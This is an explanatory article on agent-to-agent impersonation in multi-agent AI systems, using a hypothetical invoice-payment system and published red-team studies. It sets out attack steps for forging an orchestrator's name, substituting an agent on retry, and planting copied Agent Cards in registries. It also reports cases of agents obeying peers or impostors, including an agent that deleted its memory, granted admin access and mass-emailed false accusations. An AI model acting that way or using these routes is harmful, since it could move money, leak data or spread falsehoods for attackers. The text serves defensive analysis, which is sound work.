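# Agent-to-Agent Impersonation and the Six-Monthly Red-Team Exercises That Test for It

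## What agent-to-agent impersonation is

Agent-to-agent impersonation is an attack on a system of several AI agents. A message, process or service poses as an agent, and a genuine agent in the system then grants it the impersonated agent's authority. An agent here is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, so its output can be a database query or a bank transfer as well as text.

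Agent-to-agent impersonation is possible only where agents take instructions or information from one another. Velida's *Preventing Insecure Inter-Agent Communication in AI Agents* describes a health-data assistant with one agent, twelve tools and one identity, and notes that this design rules out the whole class of attack. The exposure begins when a second agent is added. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026), a review of 85 papers from 2023 to 2025, likewise treats message injection and impersonation as an attack channel that multi-agent systems add to the older ones. In that literature, papers on attacks outnumber papers on defences by 3.9 to 1, and about two thirds of the total concern what a single model takes in, such as hostile text hidden in a document.

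### Agents, protocols and authority

*Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (Bryan, Severi and colleagues), a white paper that Microsoft's AI Red Team published in April 2025, describes several ways to arrange a group of agents. (A red team attacks its own organisation's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses before attackers do.) In a hierarchical system, a planning agent called the orchestrator divides a task and delegates parts of it to agents below it. To delegate a task is to pass on some authority to perform it along with the task itself. In a collaborative system, agents of equal rank work towards agreement, and in a distributive one, the agents belong to separate systems.

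Delegation makes an agent's name valuable to an attacker because the agent receiving a task acts on the orchestrator's request, usually without seeing what lay behind it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, May 2026 joint guidance from six national cyber agencies, notes that some systems create sub-agents for particular sub-tasks. A receiving agent therefore cannot always rely on a short list of known senders.

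The Agent2Agent protocol, or A2A, is an open protocol that lets agents find one another and exchange tasks. Each A2A agent publishes an Agent Card, a file that gives its name, address, skills and login requirements, and other agents use the card to decide where to send work. The card is a self-description, so whoever can publish the file can choose the name in it. The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, is also open and connects an agent to tools and data sources. In Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (June 2026), the AI Red Team calls MCP the de facto standard for that purpose and reports 99 published vulnerabilities in MCP-related software for 2025 alone. The protocols' roles overlap in practice, since a developer can put an agent behind an MCP connection, where it looks like any other tool.

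Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines what that party may do. Programs usually authenticate by presenting a credential, which is a key, certificate or token. Either process can fail without the other. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance gives the example of a calendar bot that can access everybody's meetings when it needs only those of the user who asked. The bot is correctly identified, so the fault is in authorisation alone. In impersonation, the permission rule may be sensible (the orchestrator may order payments, for example), but the system applies it to the wrong party.

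### The invoice system

A company might use four agents to handle its supplier invoices. When a packaging supplier emails a bill for £18,000, the invoice agent extracts the supplier's name, the amount and the bank account, and sends them to the orchestrator. The orchestrator sends the account details to the supplier-records agent, which checks them against the account on file and confirms that they match. The orchestrator then instructs the payment agent, the only one with a credential that the bank accepts, to make the transfer. No person reviews bills below £25,000.

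What an impostor gains depends on the link it attacks.

- **Between the invoice agent and the orchestrator.** An impostor that passes as the invoice agent can submit a bill that no supplier ever sent, with an account number of its own choosing. By itself this achieves little, because the supplier-records agent will not find that account on file.
- **Between the supplier-records agent and the orchestrator.** Passing as the supplier-records agent removes that obstacle, since the impostor now supplies the confirmation. An attacker who can also get a doctored bill into the company's mailbox, which takes only ordinary email fraud, has enough for a theft. In the other direction, an impostor that passes as the orchestrator can ask for suppliers' bank details. If the supplier-records agent accepts changes as well as questions, the impostor can replace the account on file, and from then on a genuine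 bill with the genuine account number will fail the check while a doctored one passes.
- **Between the orchestrator and the payment agent.** An order in the orchestrator's name is the shortest route to the money. All the checking happens upstream, where the payment agent cannot see whether it took place. An impostor that passes as the payment agent gets no money directly, but it receives amounts and account numbers, and it can report a payment that never happened.

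The invoice agent handles the most hostile material, since anybody can send a bill, but an attacker would gain the least by impersonating it. The orchestrator is the most useful agent to impersonate, because two other agents act on its instructions without checking with anyone else. A company can work out where impersonation would do harm before it runs any tests, by tracing which agents follow instructions from which others.

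### Two conditions

An incident counts as agent-to-agent impersonation if both of the following hold:

1. The claimed identity of a message (the sender it names) differs from its true origin (the process that actually sent it).
2. The receiving agent acts on the authority of the claimed identity.

An attack can meet the first condition without the second. If an attacker sends the payment agent an order in the orchestrator's name and the payment agent rejects it for lack of a valid credential, the attacker has only attempted impersonation. The second condition is also unmet if the attacker, again in the orchestrator's name, asks the supplier-records agent whether it is running, because that agent would answer anyone. A fair way to decide such cases is to ask whether the receiver would have done the same for an unknown sender. If the payment agent would have paid on anyone's order, the company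 has a missing permission check, which is arguably worse, and recording the test result as impersonation would lead engineers to fix the wrong problem.

The first condition depends on which process sent the message, regardless of the credentials it presented. A thief who presents the orchestrator's stolen token from another machine will pass authentication, but the message still came from the thief's machine, so the case meets the definition. It is also among the harder cases to investigate, because the log records the claimed identity, which may be false. The six agencies point out in the Australian Signals Directorate guidance that actions under a trusted agent's identity leave audit logs that look legitimate, which delays detection.

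When the orchestrator forwards a confirmation from the supplier-records agent, it sends a message that another agent produced. The message is accurate about its origin as long as it names both agents. If it appears to come directly from the supplier-records agent, the first condition already holds, even if nobody meant any harm. A payment agent that accepts such messages cannot tell a helpful relay from a forgery.

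The definition also covers an impostor that only receives tasks. Bryan and colleagues give the example of an attacker who adds an agent named "security_agent" to a system that already has one of that name, and the workflow then passes its tasks to the new agent. The new agent has given no orders, but it entered the system under a name, through a registration or an Agent Card, and that entry is itself a message with a claimed identity. The system acts on that message when it hands over the first task, so the case meets the definition from then on, even before the false agent has replied to anything.

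### Where the term stops

Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input so that the model follows it as an instruction. Suppose a bill contains a hidden instruction, and the invoice agent follows it and reports a false amount to the orchestrator. The report really does come from the invoice agent, so an identity check passes, as it should, even though the agent's purpose has changed. Velida makes a similar point about digital signatures, that a compromised agent can send cryptographically valid messages whose content is wrong.

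A scenario in the six agencies' guidance is close to this line. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only once, at deployment. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in its workflow can then use carefully worded requests to get the agent to modify contracts and approve payments. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners call this a "confused deputy", a trusted program that an outsider manipulates into using its powers for them. It does not meet the two conditions for impersonation, because the approvals really do come from the procurement agent. It would become impersonation if the attacker copied the agent's credentials and sent the approvals from elsewhere. The invoice agent's case would also become impersonation, by means of prompt injection,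 if the hidden text caused the agent to write to the payment agent in the orchestrator's name.

An agent that poses as a human deceives a person, or a system built for people, rather than another agent. Bryan and colleagues list this separately as "user impersonation" and class it as a safety failure, whereas they class agent impersonation as a security failure. Their scenario involves no attacker. A company gives each employee an agent that arranges meetings in the employee's name, and a newcomer mistakes the agent for the colleague and tells it something important, which nobody then acts on. Help Net Security's *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* describes a case that looks less innocent, based on figures from the security company Cequence. In September 2026, a day after a large consumer platform launched a personal agent, automated traffic disguised as an ordinary desktop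 browser began to reach a telecom carrier's sites. It signed in, completed multi-factor authentication and reviewed bills. A browser update exposed it, because human customers took about two weeks to adopt the new version, while this traffic went from almost none to about 98% in some 48 hours. Cequence scored more than 270,000 of the transactions as automated but not malicious.

A bot can also pose as a known agent to a website. Over one week in October 2026, Cequence counted 414,210 visits to an online marketplace under the name of a widely used consumer AI agent. Every visit went to the sign-in page and ended in an error. The visits came from attackers trying stolen username and password pairs in bulk. According to Help Net Security, the total was about one and a half times all the genuine agent visits that Cequence counted across five industries that week. Cequence sells protection against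 such traffic, and the marketplace figure covers a single site over seven days.

The visits meet the first condition because the name was false. They are doubtful on the second, even if a website counts as the receiving agent, because nothing in the report indicates that the marketplace allowed the traffic anything because of its name. Other sites might have. TechIntelPro's *DataDome report finds most organizations flying blind as agentic traffic surges* relays a warning from DataDome, another vendor, about sites that admit known crawlers based only on the user-agent string, the line of text in which a browser or bot gives its own name. An impostor can get into such a site by copying the string of a crawler it admits. The 414,210 visits are good evidence that using a false name at scale takes almost no effort, but they don't show how common impostors are among a company's own agents.

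### How the main frameworks classify it

OWASP (2025), a non-profit known for its lists of software risks, published a Top 10 for agentic applications on 9 December 2025, the work of more than 100 experts. The list has no single entry for impersonation. Resilient Cyber's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* paraphrases ASI03, "Identity and Privilege Abuse", as covering attackers who exploit the trust between agents to gain access, by manipulating delegation chains, inherited roles or an agent's context. ASI07, "Insecure Inter-Agent Communication", covers exchanges between agents that lack proper checks on the sender or on the message's integrity or meaning. Velida distinguishes the two by saying that ASI03 concerns misused credentials and permissions, while ASI07 concerns messages compromised in real time.

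That line divides impersonation by the attacker's means, so a stolen token goes under ASI03 and a forged message under ASI07. Vendor guides to the list don't make the division any cleaner. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic Top 10 Survival Guide* puts "cross-agent impersonation" under ASI03, but puts impersonated tools and connections to outside agents under ASI04, the supply chain entry. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI07* puts the false registration of an A2A agent under ASI07, so a false Agent Card could go under either ASI04 or ASI07. ASI03 and ASI07 also cover much more than impersonation. ASI07 includes eavesdropping and what an observer can infer from the timing of messages. According to PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03*, ASI03 includes a low-privilege agent that relays valid-looking instructions to a more powerful one, and the low-privilege agent may well be using its own name.

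The evidence for the two entries is thinner than the launch suggested. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the post that introduced the list, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) insist that none of the ten risks is theoretical. They name an incident for six of them, but not for ASI03 or ASI07. They may know of cases they left out of a short blog post, but the post doesn't show how often agents impersonate one another in the field.

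Microsoft's two categories come closer to the definition above, though each covers only part of it. Bryan and colleagues define "agent impersonation" as the introduction of a new malicious agent that impersonates an existing one and that the other agents accept. This meets both conditions of the definition, but the restriction to a *new* agent leaves out an existing agent that takes a false name and a plain script with a stolen token. They also expect impersonation to have less impact than outright compromise of an agent. That is not obviously true in the invoice system, where a false orchestrator can empty the account but a compromised invoice agent still has to get past the supplier-records check.

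"Inter-agent trust escalation", which Microsoft added in June 2026, fills part of the gap. In this failure, a compromised agent gives a false identity or overstates its permissions to an orchestrator that does not independently verify the claim. Only the false identity is impersonation. If the invoice agent falsely claims under its own name that it has clearance to approve payments, that is an authorisation failure. The two categories also have different grounds. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) cited the company's own red-team work and interviews with outside practitioners, but a year later Microsoft described that first version as largely forward-looking. The 2026 additions are based on twelve months of engagements against deployed systems, though the published summary does not report how often inter-agent trust escalation occurred.

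The Australian Signals Directorate wrote its guidance with two American agencies (CISA and the NSA) and the national cyber centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies put "identity spoofing and agent impersonation" under one heading within privilege risks, and explain it mainly in terms of keys and tokens that organisations leave unchanged for long periods, share among several agents or protect badly. The heading is broad enough to include an attacker who poses as a user. The agencies list misplaced trust in messages between agents separately, under structural risks, which is much the same division that OWASP makes.

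The definitions classify four incidents in the invoice system as follows. The last is not impersonation, and the frameworks all put it in a separate category.

| Incident | OWASP | Microsoft | Australian Signals Directorate and partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new agent joins under the supplier-records agent's name | ASI07, or ASI04 if it arrives as an outside component | Agent impersonation | Identity spoofing and agent impersonation |
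| A script presents the orchestrator's stolen token to the payment agent | ASI03 | No close fit in either category | Identity spoofing and agent impersonation |
| The compromised invoice agent answers the orchestrator as the supplier-records agent | ASI07, with ASI03 if it gains permissions | Inter-agent trust escalation | Identity spoofing and agent impersonation; also structural risks |
| The invoice agent, after a prompt injection, reports a false amount under its own name | ASI01, the hijacking of an agent's goal | Agent compromise or goal hijacking | Behaviour risks |

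A team that plans its tests from one framework will therefore miss something. If it covers only ASI07, or only Microsoft's two categories, it may not test the use of a stolen token.

The broad agreement among these documents is only partly independent evidence that the threat is serious, because some of the same people contributed to more than one of them. Pete Bryan led Microsoft's 2025 taxonomy, and Sotiropoulos and colleagues list him and another leader of Microsoft's AI Red Team on the board that reviewed the OWASP list. In Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI*, Bryan says that the team helped shape the list. Microsoft's taxonomy also draws on an earlier OWASP document on agentic threats. This overlap doesn't count against the categories, but OWASP and Microsoft should count for rather less than two independent sources.

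## False names, roles and positions inside a workflow

An attacker does not need a stolen credential if the receiving agent does not check for one. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that agents below an orchestrator carry out its instructions without independent verification. The system must still attribute each message to a sender, either by the name written in the message or by the message's position in the workflow. An attacker can forge a name by typing it. Taking over a position is harder, but the resulting message contains no false name to detect.

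### A name typed into a message

A language model receives its input as one sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text. That sequence includes the developer's instructions, earlier messages, retrieved documents and the line that names the sender. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agents of Chaos* that instructions and data are therefore fundamentally indistinguishable to the model, so it cannot reliably authenticate an instruction. Software outside the model can check a sender's credential before the message reaches the model, which otherwise receives the sender's name only as text.

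In the invoice system, suppose that the four agents exchange messages through a shared channel. A small reporting script can also post there, because it publishes the day's totals. An attack on the payment agent could run as follows:

1. The attacker takes control of the reporting script, which nobody guards closely because it cannot move money.
2. The script posts a message that opens with the orchestrator's name, states that the supplier-records check has passed, and orders a payment of £18,000 to the attacker's account.
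3. The payment agent's software copies the message into the model's input, below the developer's instruction to pay what the orchestrator orders.
4. The model treats the text as an order from the orchestrator and calls the payment tool.
5. The bank accepts the transfer, because the payment agent presents its own genuine credential.

Both conditions for impersonation hold here if the payment agent would have refused the same order from the script under its own name. If the channel stamps each message with its real sender, the model's input contains the script's name in the stamp and the orchestrator's in the text. The model may well go by the stamp, but this isn't guaranteed.

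A claimed role can work as well as a claimed name. The script could sign as the compliance agent, although the company has no such agent. If the model's input doesn't list the system's agents, the model has nothing to check the claim against.

### Orders from another agent

The attack works only if the model will act for another agent. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 17 models. Each model was set up as an agent that could run commands on a computer and was instructed to work securely. The malicious command installed a program that connected the computer to the attacker's machine, and an attempt counted as a success only if that machine received the connection.

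The command reached the 17 models by three routes. When the user sent it directly, 7 models ran it. When a harmless user asked a question and the agent looked up a document that contained the command in hidden text, 9 ran it. When one agent read the doctored document and asked a second agent, which had the command tool, to do the work, 14 (82.4%) ran it.

That percentage is not the share of models that refused a user and then obeyed a peer. Set side by side, the model-by-model results for the user and peer routes come out like this:

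| | Ran the command for a peer | Did not run it for a peer |
|---|---|---|
| **Ran it for the user** | 6 | 1 |
| **Did not run it for the user** | 8 | 2 |

Eight models switched from refusing to obeying, which is 47% of all the models and 80% of the ten that had refused the user. The paper's summary table also lists Llama 3 8B as having refused the user, which would raise the number that switched to nine. Gemini 2.5 Flash did the opposite and ran the command only for the user.

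The two routes differed in more than the sender. On the peer route, the second agent's instructions stated that other agents would invoke it to complete specific operations, so handling peer requests was part of its assigned role. The first agent also wrote its own request, and may have dropped some of the wording that made the original look suspicious. Lupinacci and colleagues attribute the gap to the trust that models place in other agents. That explanation is reasonable, but the design can't rule out these alternatives.

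A later edition of the paper weakens the contrast. It covers 18 models, each tested with six versions of the malicious request. At least one version worked on 17 of the 18 when it came from the user, and on all 18 when it came from a peer. Only one model, then, was vulnerable to a peer but not to the user. The peer route still looks easier, since a single version of the request worked there on every model, while the best version hidden in a document worked on 14.

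The agent that passed on the command was genuine, so none of this was impersonation. The experiment is still evidence of what an impostor would gain by passing as a peer, because the receiving models did little to check a command that came from one.

Lupinacci and colleagues also repeated the peer attack on three of the models with a tool that could only test a network connection. In all three cases, the second agent extracted the network address from the request and ignored the rest, so the attack failed. The attack succeeded again on all three models when the tool was a file-search program with an option to run other commands. By the same logic, an impostor could do much more with a payment tool that accepts any account number than with one that takes a supplier's reference and looks up the account itself.

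All 18 models date from 2025 or earlier. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) tested some newer models against false agents, but did not compare their responses to a user's order and a peer's. It is therefore unclear whether current models still treat the two differently.

### A claim of authority in the user's request

Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *TAMAS*, built a benchmark of attacks on multi-agent systems, one of which they call impersonation. In slightly simplified notation, their attacker adds a phrase x to the user's request q so as to maximise

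E[ 1( M(q ⊕ x, O, T, P) = m ) ]

M is the multi-agent system, and ⊕ joins the two pieces of text. O is what the agents observe as they work, T is their tools, P is their standing instructions and m is the malicious action. The function 1(…) equals 1 if the system performs m and 0 if it does not, so its expected value E over many requests is the attack success rate. The phrase attributes the request to someone with authority, such as an administrator.

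In this formula, the attacker changes only the user's request, not any agent's instructions or the messages between agents. In the benchmark's formula for a compromised agent, by contrast, the attacker rewrites that agent's part of P. The equivalent in the invoice system would be an employee who requests a payment and falsely says that the finance director has approved it. If the orchestrator believes this, the order it sends to the payment agent is genuine.

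Kavathekar and colleagues wrote ten impersonation cases in each of five fields (news, education, finance, healthcare and law), with a team of four agents for each field. An attack succeeded if an agent called the tool for the malicious action. The success rates below are for three arrangements of AutoGen, an open-source framework for multi-agent systems. Magentic-One has a central orchestrator, in Round Robin the agents take turns in a fixed order, and in Swarm each agent chooses the next. Each rate is a percentage of the 50 cases for that model and arrangement.

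| Model | Magentic-One | Round Robin | Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82 | 70 | 90 |
| GPT-4o | 78 | 88 | 92 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78 | 98 | 94 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 90 | 54 | 52 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 44 | 40 | 54 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 88 | 92 | 76 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 80 | 88 | 92 |
| Qwen3 32B | 80 | 92 | 94 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78 | 86 | 84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84 | 94 | 92 |
| *Average* | *78* | *80* | *82* |

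The averages barely differ, but Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's low attack success rates, 40% in Round Robin and 44% under a central orchestrator, have different causes. In Round Robin, the system refused 60% of the requests, either at once or partway through. Under the orchestrator it refused none, and attacks failed only because the agents tried to carry out the request and couldn't. A red team that records only the success rate could not distinguish refusals from failed attempts.

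Much of the apparent advantage of a second framework, CrewAI, comes from one model, Llama 3.1 8B. On the benchmark's safety score, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines all six types of attack, CrewAI averages about 37 in its centralised arrangement and 36 in its fixed-order one, while Llama 3.1 8B scores 77 and 91. Kavathekar and colleagues credit CrewAI's better results to its practice of assigning tasks to agents in advance. The other six models average about 30 in CrewAI's centralised arrangement, close to their average of 31 in AutoGen's. In the fixed-order arrangement, they still do somewhat better in CrewAI, averaging about 27 against 21.

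The benchmark is weak evidence about one agent posing as another, because the false claim is about who approved a request and appears in a message from the user. It is also unclear how much the claim raises the success rate. Kavathekar and colleagues attribute the high success rates to the priority that agents give to apparent authority, but their 300 attack cases do not include the same malicious requests without the authority phrase. Ordinary prompt injection, with no such claim, succeeded about as often under a central orchestrator (82% on average) and less often in Swarm (68%). Those cases used different requests and extra tools, so the comparison can't isolate the claim's effect. A company can measure the effect of a false name by sending each test order twice, once with the orchestrator's name and once without it.

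### The same false name in a new channel

Shapira and colleagues studied agents in a setting closer to a real deployment. Each agent had its own machine, email account and long-term memory, and talked to people and other agents on the chat service Discord. Over two weeks in early 2026, twenty researchers tried to make the agents misbehave.

One researcher asked an agent called Ash for private information about other users. Ash refused and flagged the requests as suspicious. The researcher then changed their Discord display name to "Chris", the name of Ash's owner, and tried again in the same channel. This failed because Discord gives every account a fixed user ID, and Ash recognized the ID from the earlier requests.

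The researcher, still using the name "Chris", next opened a private channel with Ash. Ash had no access there to the earlier conversation or to the suspicions it had recorded. It relied on the display name and the tone of the messages, and began to comply. It deleted the files that held its memory and configuration, changed its own name and gave the impostor administrative access.

The impostor used the same account and false name in both channels, so Ash responded differently because of the history available to it in each. It had refused because it remembered one suspicious account, and it had no permanent way to recognise its owner. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's fixed ID into the agent's instructions, which would help on Discord but not on a platform without such an ID. A payment agent that starts a fresh session for each bill is always in the position Ash was in after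 the change of channel. A test that sends ten false orders within one session could therefore make the agent look much more vigilant than it would be against a single order in a new session.

After the two weeks, another researcher used the trick to pose as Chris. She told Ash about a made-up emergency, including accusations against a named person, and asked it to tell everyone it could. Ash emailed its whole contact list. It also tried to post on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but its account there had been temporarily suspended.

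In both cases the researcher impersonated a human owner, so neither is agent-to-agent impersonation. The emails that followed do not qualify either, since Ash sent them, but they show how an agent that accepts a false identity once can then send false content under its own name.

Several researchers had tried to pose as the owner before anyone succeeded, and some other attempts failed outright:

- **False markers of authority.** A researcher sent an agent fake configuration commands and tags that imitated an administrator's override. The agent refused in more than 14 variations and described the tags as text without any connection to real privileges.
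- **A forged sender address.** A researcher asked an agent to send an email that appeared to come from someone else's account. The agent identified this as spoofing and refused, even after the researcher described it as a harmless exercise.
- **A report of a stolen account.** A researcher emailed two agents, Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor now controlled the owner's accounts. Both refused to believe it. To make sure, they asked the owner's Discord account whether it was genuine, although that was one of the accounts supposedly under the impostor's control.

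The refusals over false markers are less reassuring for the invoice system than they look, because the requests were obviously harmful, such as asking for instructions for stealing a car. Shapira and colleagues think the agent was responding to that content. An order to pay a supplier £18,000 contains nothing harmful and is routine for the payment agent, so the only thing wrong with it is who sent it.

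Doug and Mira also took each other's agreement as confirmation, although both relied on the same Discord account. A second agent is a weak check if it uses the same evidence, and perhaps a weaker one if it also runs on the same model. *When AI Agents Clash*, a trade-press report on a study by the AI company Anthropic, relays a warning that similar models reason in similar ways, so one agent's bad decision can spread quickly through a network.

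There is one second-hand report of an agent posing as another agent, apparently without a human attacker telling it to. A forum thread, *Patterns and problems in multiagent systems*, quotes an article about agents that sabotaged one another, partly with malicious code disguised as another agent's. The quoted passage doesn't establish whether any agent was deceived.

### A place in the workflow

A system can ignore the names in its messages and still have no real check on identity. The orchestrator in the invoice system might be a program with a fixed step called "check supplier". It sends the account details to that step's address and treats whatever comes back as the supplier-records agent's answer. Bappy and colleagues argue that current frameworks generally identify agents by their position in the workflow rather than by a lasting credential.

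They state the difference as a condition. Let a be an agent, p the process that answers, and id(p) the identity that the system assigns to that process. A sound system would satisfy

id(p) = a if and only if verify(p, a) = 1

where verify is a cryptographic check that p holds a's credential. Under identification by position, the rule is instead that id(p) = a whenever p answers at a's position. An attacker's process that answers there becomes agent a for the system's purposes, even though verify(p, a) = 0, because nothing ever runs the check. Bappy and colleagues call the attack silent agent substitution, or a Sybil attack, an older term for the use of false identities in a network.

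Retries are the weak moment. When a call fails, the framework sends the task to the same position again, and the process that answers the second time may legitimately differ from the first, for instance because the agent has restarted on another machine. A change of process is therefore no cause for alarm. In the invoice system, with a doctored bill already in the company's mailbox, the attack would run like this:

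1. The orchestrator sends the bill's account number to the "check supplier" step.
2. The supplier-records agent does not answer in time. The attacker may have overloaded it, or may simply have waited for an ordinary fault.
3. The orchestrator tries again. By now the attacker's process is answering at the step's address, and it replies in the usual format that the account matches.
4. The orchestrator records the reply as the supplier-records agent's and orders the payment.

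Answering at that address is much harder than typing a name, because the attacker needs some foothold inside the company's systems. But the false reply then contains nothing a model could flag as suspicious, because the orchestrator's own software supplies the supplier-records agent's name and the order that reaches the payment agent is genuine.

A slow agent may still answer after its replacement has. Two replies to one request, especially if they disagree, are among the few traces this attack would leave, and a framework that silently discards the late reply loses this evidence. Signing messages with a key that only the genuine agent holds would prevent the attack, as long as the orchestrator checks the signature on every attempt, not just the first.

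### Open workflows and actual attacks

Bappy and colleagues looked for this weakness in 147 traces, which are step-by-step records of agents at work. The traces come from TRAIL, an existing collection in which people had labelled 836 errors. The researchers kept the errors that an attacker could induce, that recurred at the same point in the workflow, and that spoiled work beyond where they began. Silent substitution accounted for 131 of the errors and appeared in 77 of the traces (52.4%).

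Those 77 traces are runs in which, on the researchers' reading, an attacker could have exploited what went wrong. Nobody was attacking the agents, which were working through two standard sets of test problems. In 45 traces, for example, agents repeated a tool call after an error without verifying that the second call reached the same destination as the first. All 147 traces had perfect security scores in TRAIL, and Bappy and colleagues take this as proof that existing automated evaluation misses the problem. A simpler explanation is that the scores were right because no breach had occurred.

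The share was 83.9% (26 of 31 traces) on SWE-Bench, a set of software repair tasks, and 44.0% (51 of 116) on GAIA, a set of general research questions. The SWE-Bench runs used a single agent, so there was no second agent to impersonate, and the higher figure measures how often one agent's tool calls went unchecked. The GAIA figure is more relevant because one agent delegated to another in those runs. But it shows only that unchecked handovers are common in one simple design, and doesn't estimate how often an attacker gets in.

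Bappy and colleagues built a workflow of ten agents, three of which worked in parallel, and replaced up to two of those three with false agents. The attack counted as a success if the later agents accepted the false output and passed it on. This happened in 76% to 78% of runs, depending on whether the agents used GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Kimi K2.5. The experimenters installed the false agents themselves, so the rate does not measure how hard it is for an impostor to get into the workflow.

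The three models differ by only two percentage points, whereas results for false claims of authority in Kavathekar and colleagues' tests ranged from 40% to 98%. The comparison is loose because those tests covered more models and older ones. Still, it fits Bappy and colleagues' argument that a better model gives little protection when the software around it should make a check but doesn't.

The paper's numbers are not all consistent. It reports 1,080 runs, which would fit thirty tasks, but twenty tasks, three versions of each attack, four attacks and three models make 720. It also describes prompt injection as the most effective of the four attacks but gives it the lowest success rates. The experiment probably can't support a rate more precise than about three quarters.

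Accepting the false output did not always ruin the result, because reviewing agents near the end of the workflow filtered some of it out. Final accuracy therefore fell less than under the other attacks. But the workflow seldom recovered once a substitution had succeeded. The best recovery rate was 22%, with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The invoice system would do worse because it has no reviewer after the payment agent, so the money would have left the account before anyone looked at the result.

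## Fake agents in directories and approval screens

An attacker needs a foothold in a company's systems to take over a position in a workflow. If the company lets its agents find new partners, an outside attacker may instead be able to get a fake agent chosen. This happens before the first task, when a program picks an agent from a directory or a person approves one on a screen.

### From directory entry to first task

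In A2A, a client agent gives a task to a remote agent. *A2ABreak* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes the Agent Card as the client's only basis for trusting everything that follows. The protocol deliberately hides a remote agent's reasoning and tools so that companies can offer agents to one another without exposing how they work. The client therefore can't check the card against the remote agent's reasoning or tools.

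Suppose that the invoice company begins to buy from overseas. Instead of sending every account check to one fixed address, it lets the orchestrator look up suitable agents in a directory, called a registry. An attacker could forge something at nearly every step:

1. **Finding a card.** The orchestrator searches the registry for agents that check suppliers' bank accounts. Anyone who can publish there, with or without permission, can add an entry that the company never authorised.
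2. **Reading the name and skills.** The new card can copy the genuine supplier-records agent's card word for word and change only the address. If the registry rejects duplicate names, the attacker can replace a Latin letter with the Cyrillic one that looks the same.
3. **Selecting an agent.** A model compares the cards and picks one. The attacker can exaggerate the skills on the false card to win the comparison.
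4. **Logging in.** The orchestrator logs in by whatever method the card declares. This proves the orchestrator's identity to the remote agent, and the encrypted connection shows at most that the orchestrator reached the address on the card. Neither helps when that address belongs to the attacker.
5. **Sending the task.** The orchestrator sends the supplier's name, the amount and the account number. The impostor keeps the data and replies that the account matches.

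The copied card meets both conditions for impersonation once the orchestrator accepts that reply, because the name on the card doesn't belong to the process behind it and the orchestrator relies on that name. An agent that exaggerates its skills under its own name doesn't meet the first condition, so an identity check won't find it, though it may do as much damage.

### How models choose between cards

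In *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026) tested the selection step on its own. They used the selection code from a sample system that combines A2A and MCP to give GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro a list of Agent Cards and a request to book a flight, and the model had to name the card it would use. There were 106 requests, and the list held two competing cards for an air-ticketing agent and cards for more general agents, such as a planner.

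| Difference between the two ticketing cards | Card the models preferred | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| The copy's name is three times as long, with the same meaning | The shorter name | 96.7% |
| The copy repeats the original description three times | The longer description | 89.6% |
| One description is positive and the other negative | The positive one | About 98% |
| The two descriptions are closer in tone | The more positive one | 84% |

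The altered copy had the longer name and lost, so the 96.7% is not an attack success rate. An attacker might do better with a name shorter than the original's, but Qiao and colleagues did not try one.

The second trial is the most worrying of the four. All the remaining choices went to the general orchestrator agent, so the original ticketing card won none, although the copy contained no new information. The third trial is less realistic because no honest company describes its own agent in negative terms. The 84% in the fourth is probably a better guide to what flattering wording can do. In the third trial, Qiao and colleagues also compared a local address with a randomly generated one, and the result changed by only half a percentage point. This suggests that where the task would go had little effect on the models' choices.

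The experiment ended once a model chose a card, so it didn't measure what an impostor could do afterwards. The paper also doesn't report whether the order of the cards varied, and a model may favour the first card. Both models were more than a year old when the paper appeared.

*A2ASecBench* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) gave models a harder choice. Each model saw ten cards, one genuine and the rest lookalikes with a single small change, and the attack succeeded if the model failed to pick the genuine card. Across 100 cases in each field, the attack's average success rate was 82.0% in travel, 81.6% in healthcare and 82.8% in finance. The averages cover Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 4, the most resistant of the five.

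Those rates sound alarming until one works out what guessing would produce. A model that picked one of ten cards at random would miss the genuine one 90% of the time, so these models did somewhat better than chance. The same problem affects a follow-up test, in which Li and colleagues varied the number of lookalikes and found a steep rise in the success rate. With k lookalikes and one genuine card, a random choice fails with probability k/(k + 1), which gives the last column here:

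| Lookalikes | Measured success rate | Rate under random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 76% | 75% |
| 5 | 87% | 83% |
| 7 | 95% | 88% |
| 10 | 99% | 91% |

Most of the rise is what chance alone would produce as lookalikes are added. The models did a little worse than chance with more lookalikes, though, so something may have steered them away from the genuine card. One lookalike, for instance, has a slightly higher version number, which a model might take for an update. The 99% is well above the 82% in the main results, perhaps because that figure is an average across five models.

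A second difficulty is that eight of the nine kinds of lookalike card keep the genuine agent's address. Li and colleagues published the instructions they used to generate the cards. Three of the eight kinds put a Cyrillic letter into the agent's name, its description or the name of a skill, and another raises the version number by one. A model that chose any of the eight would still have sent the task to the right place, but the test would have counted a successful attack.

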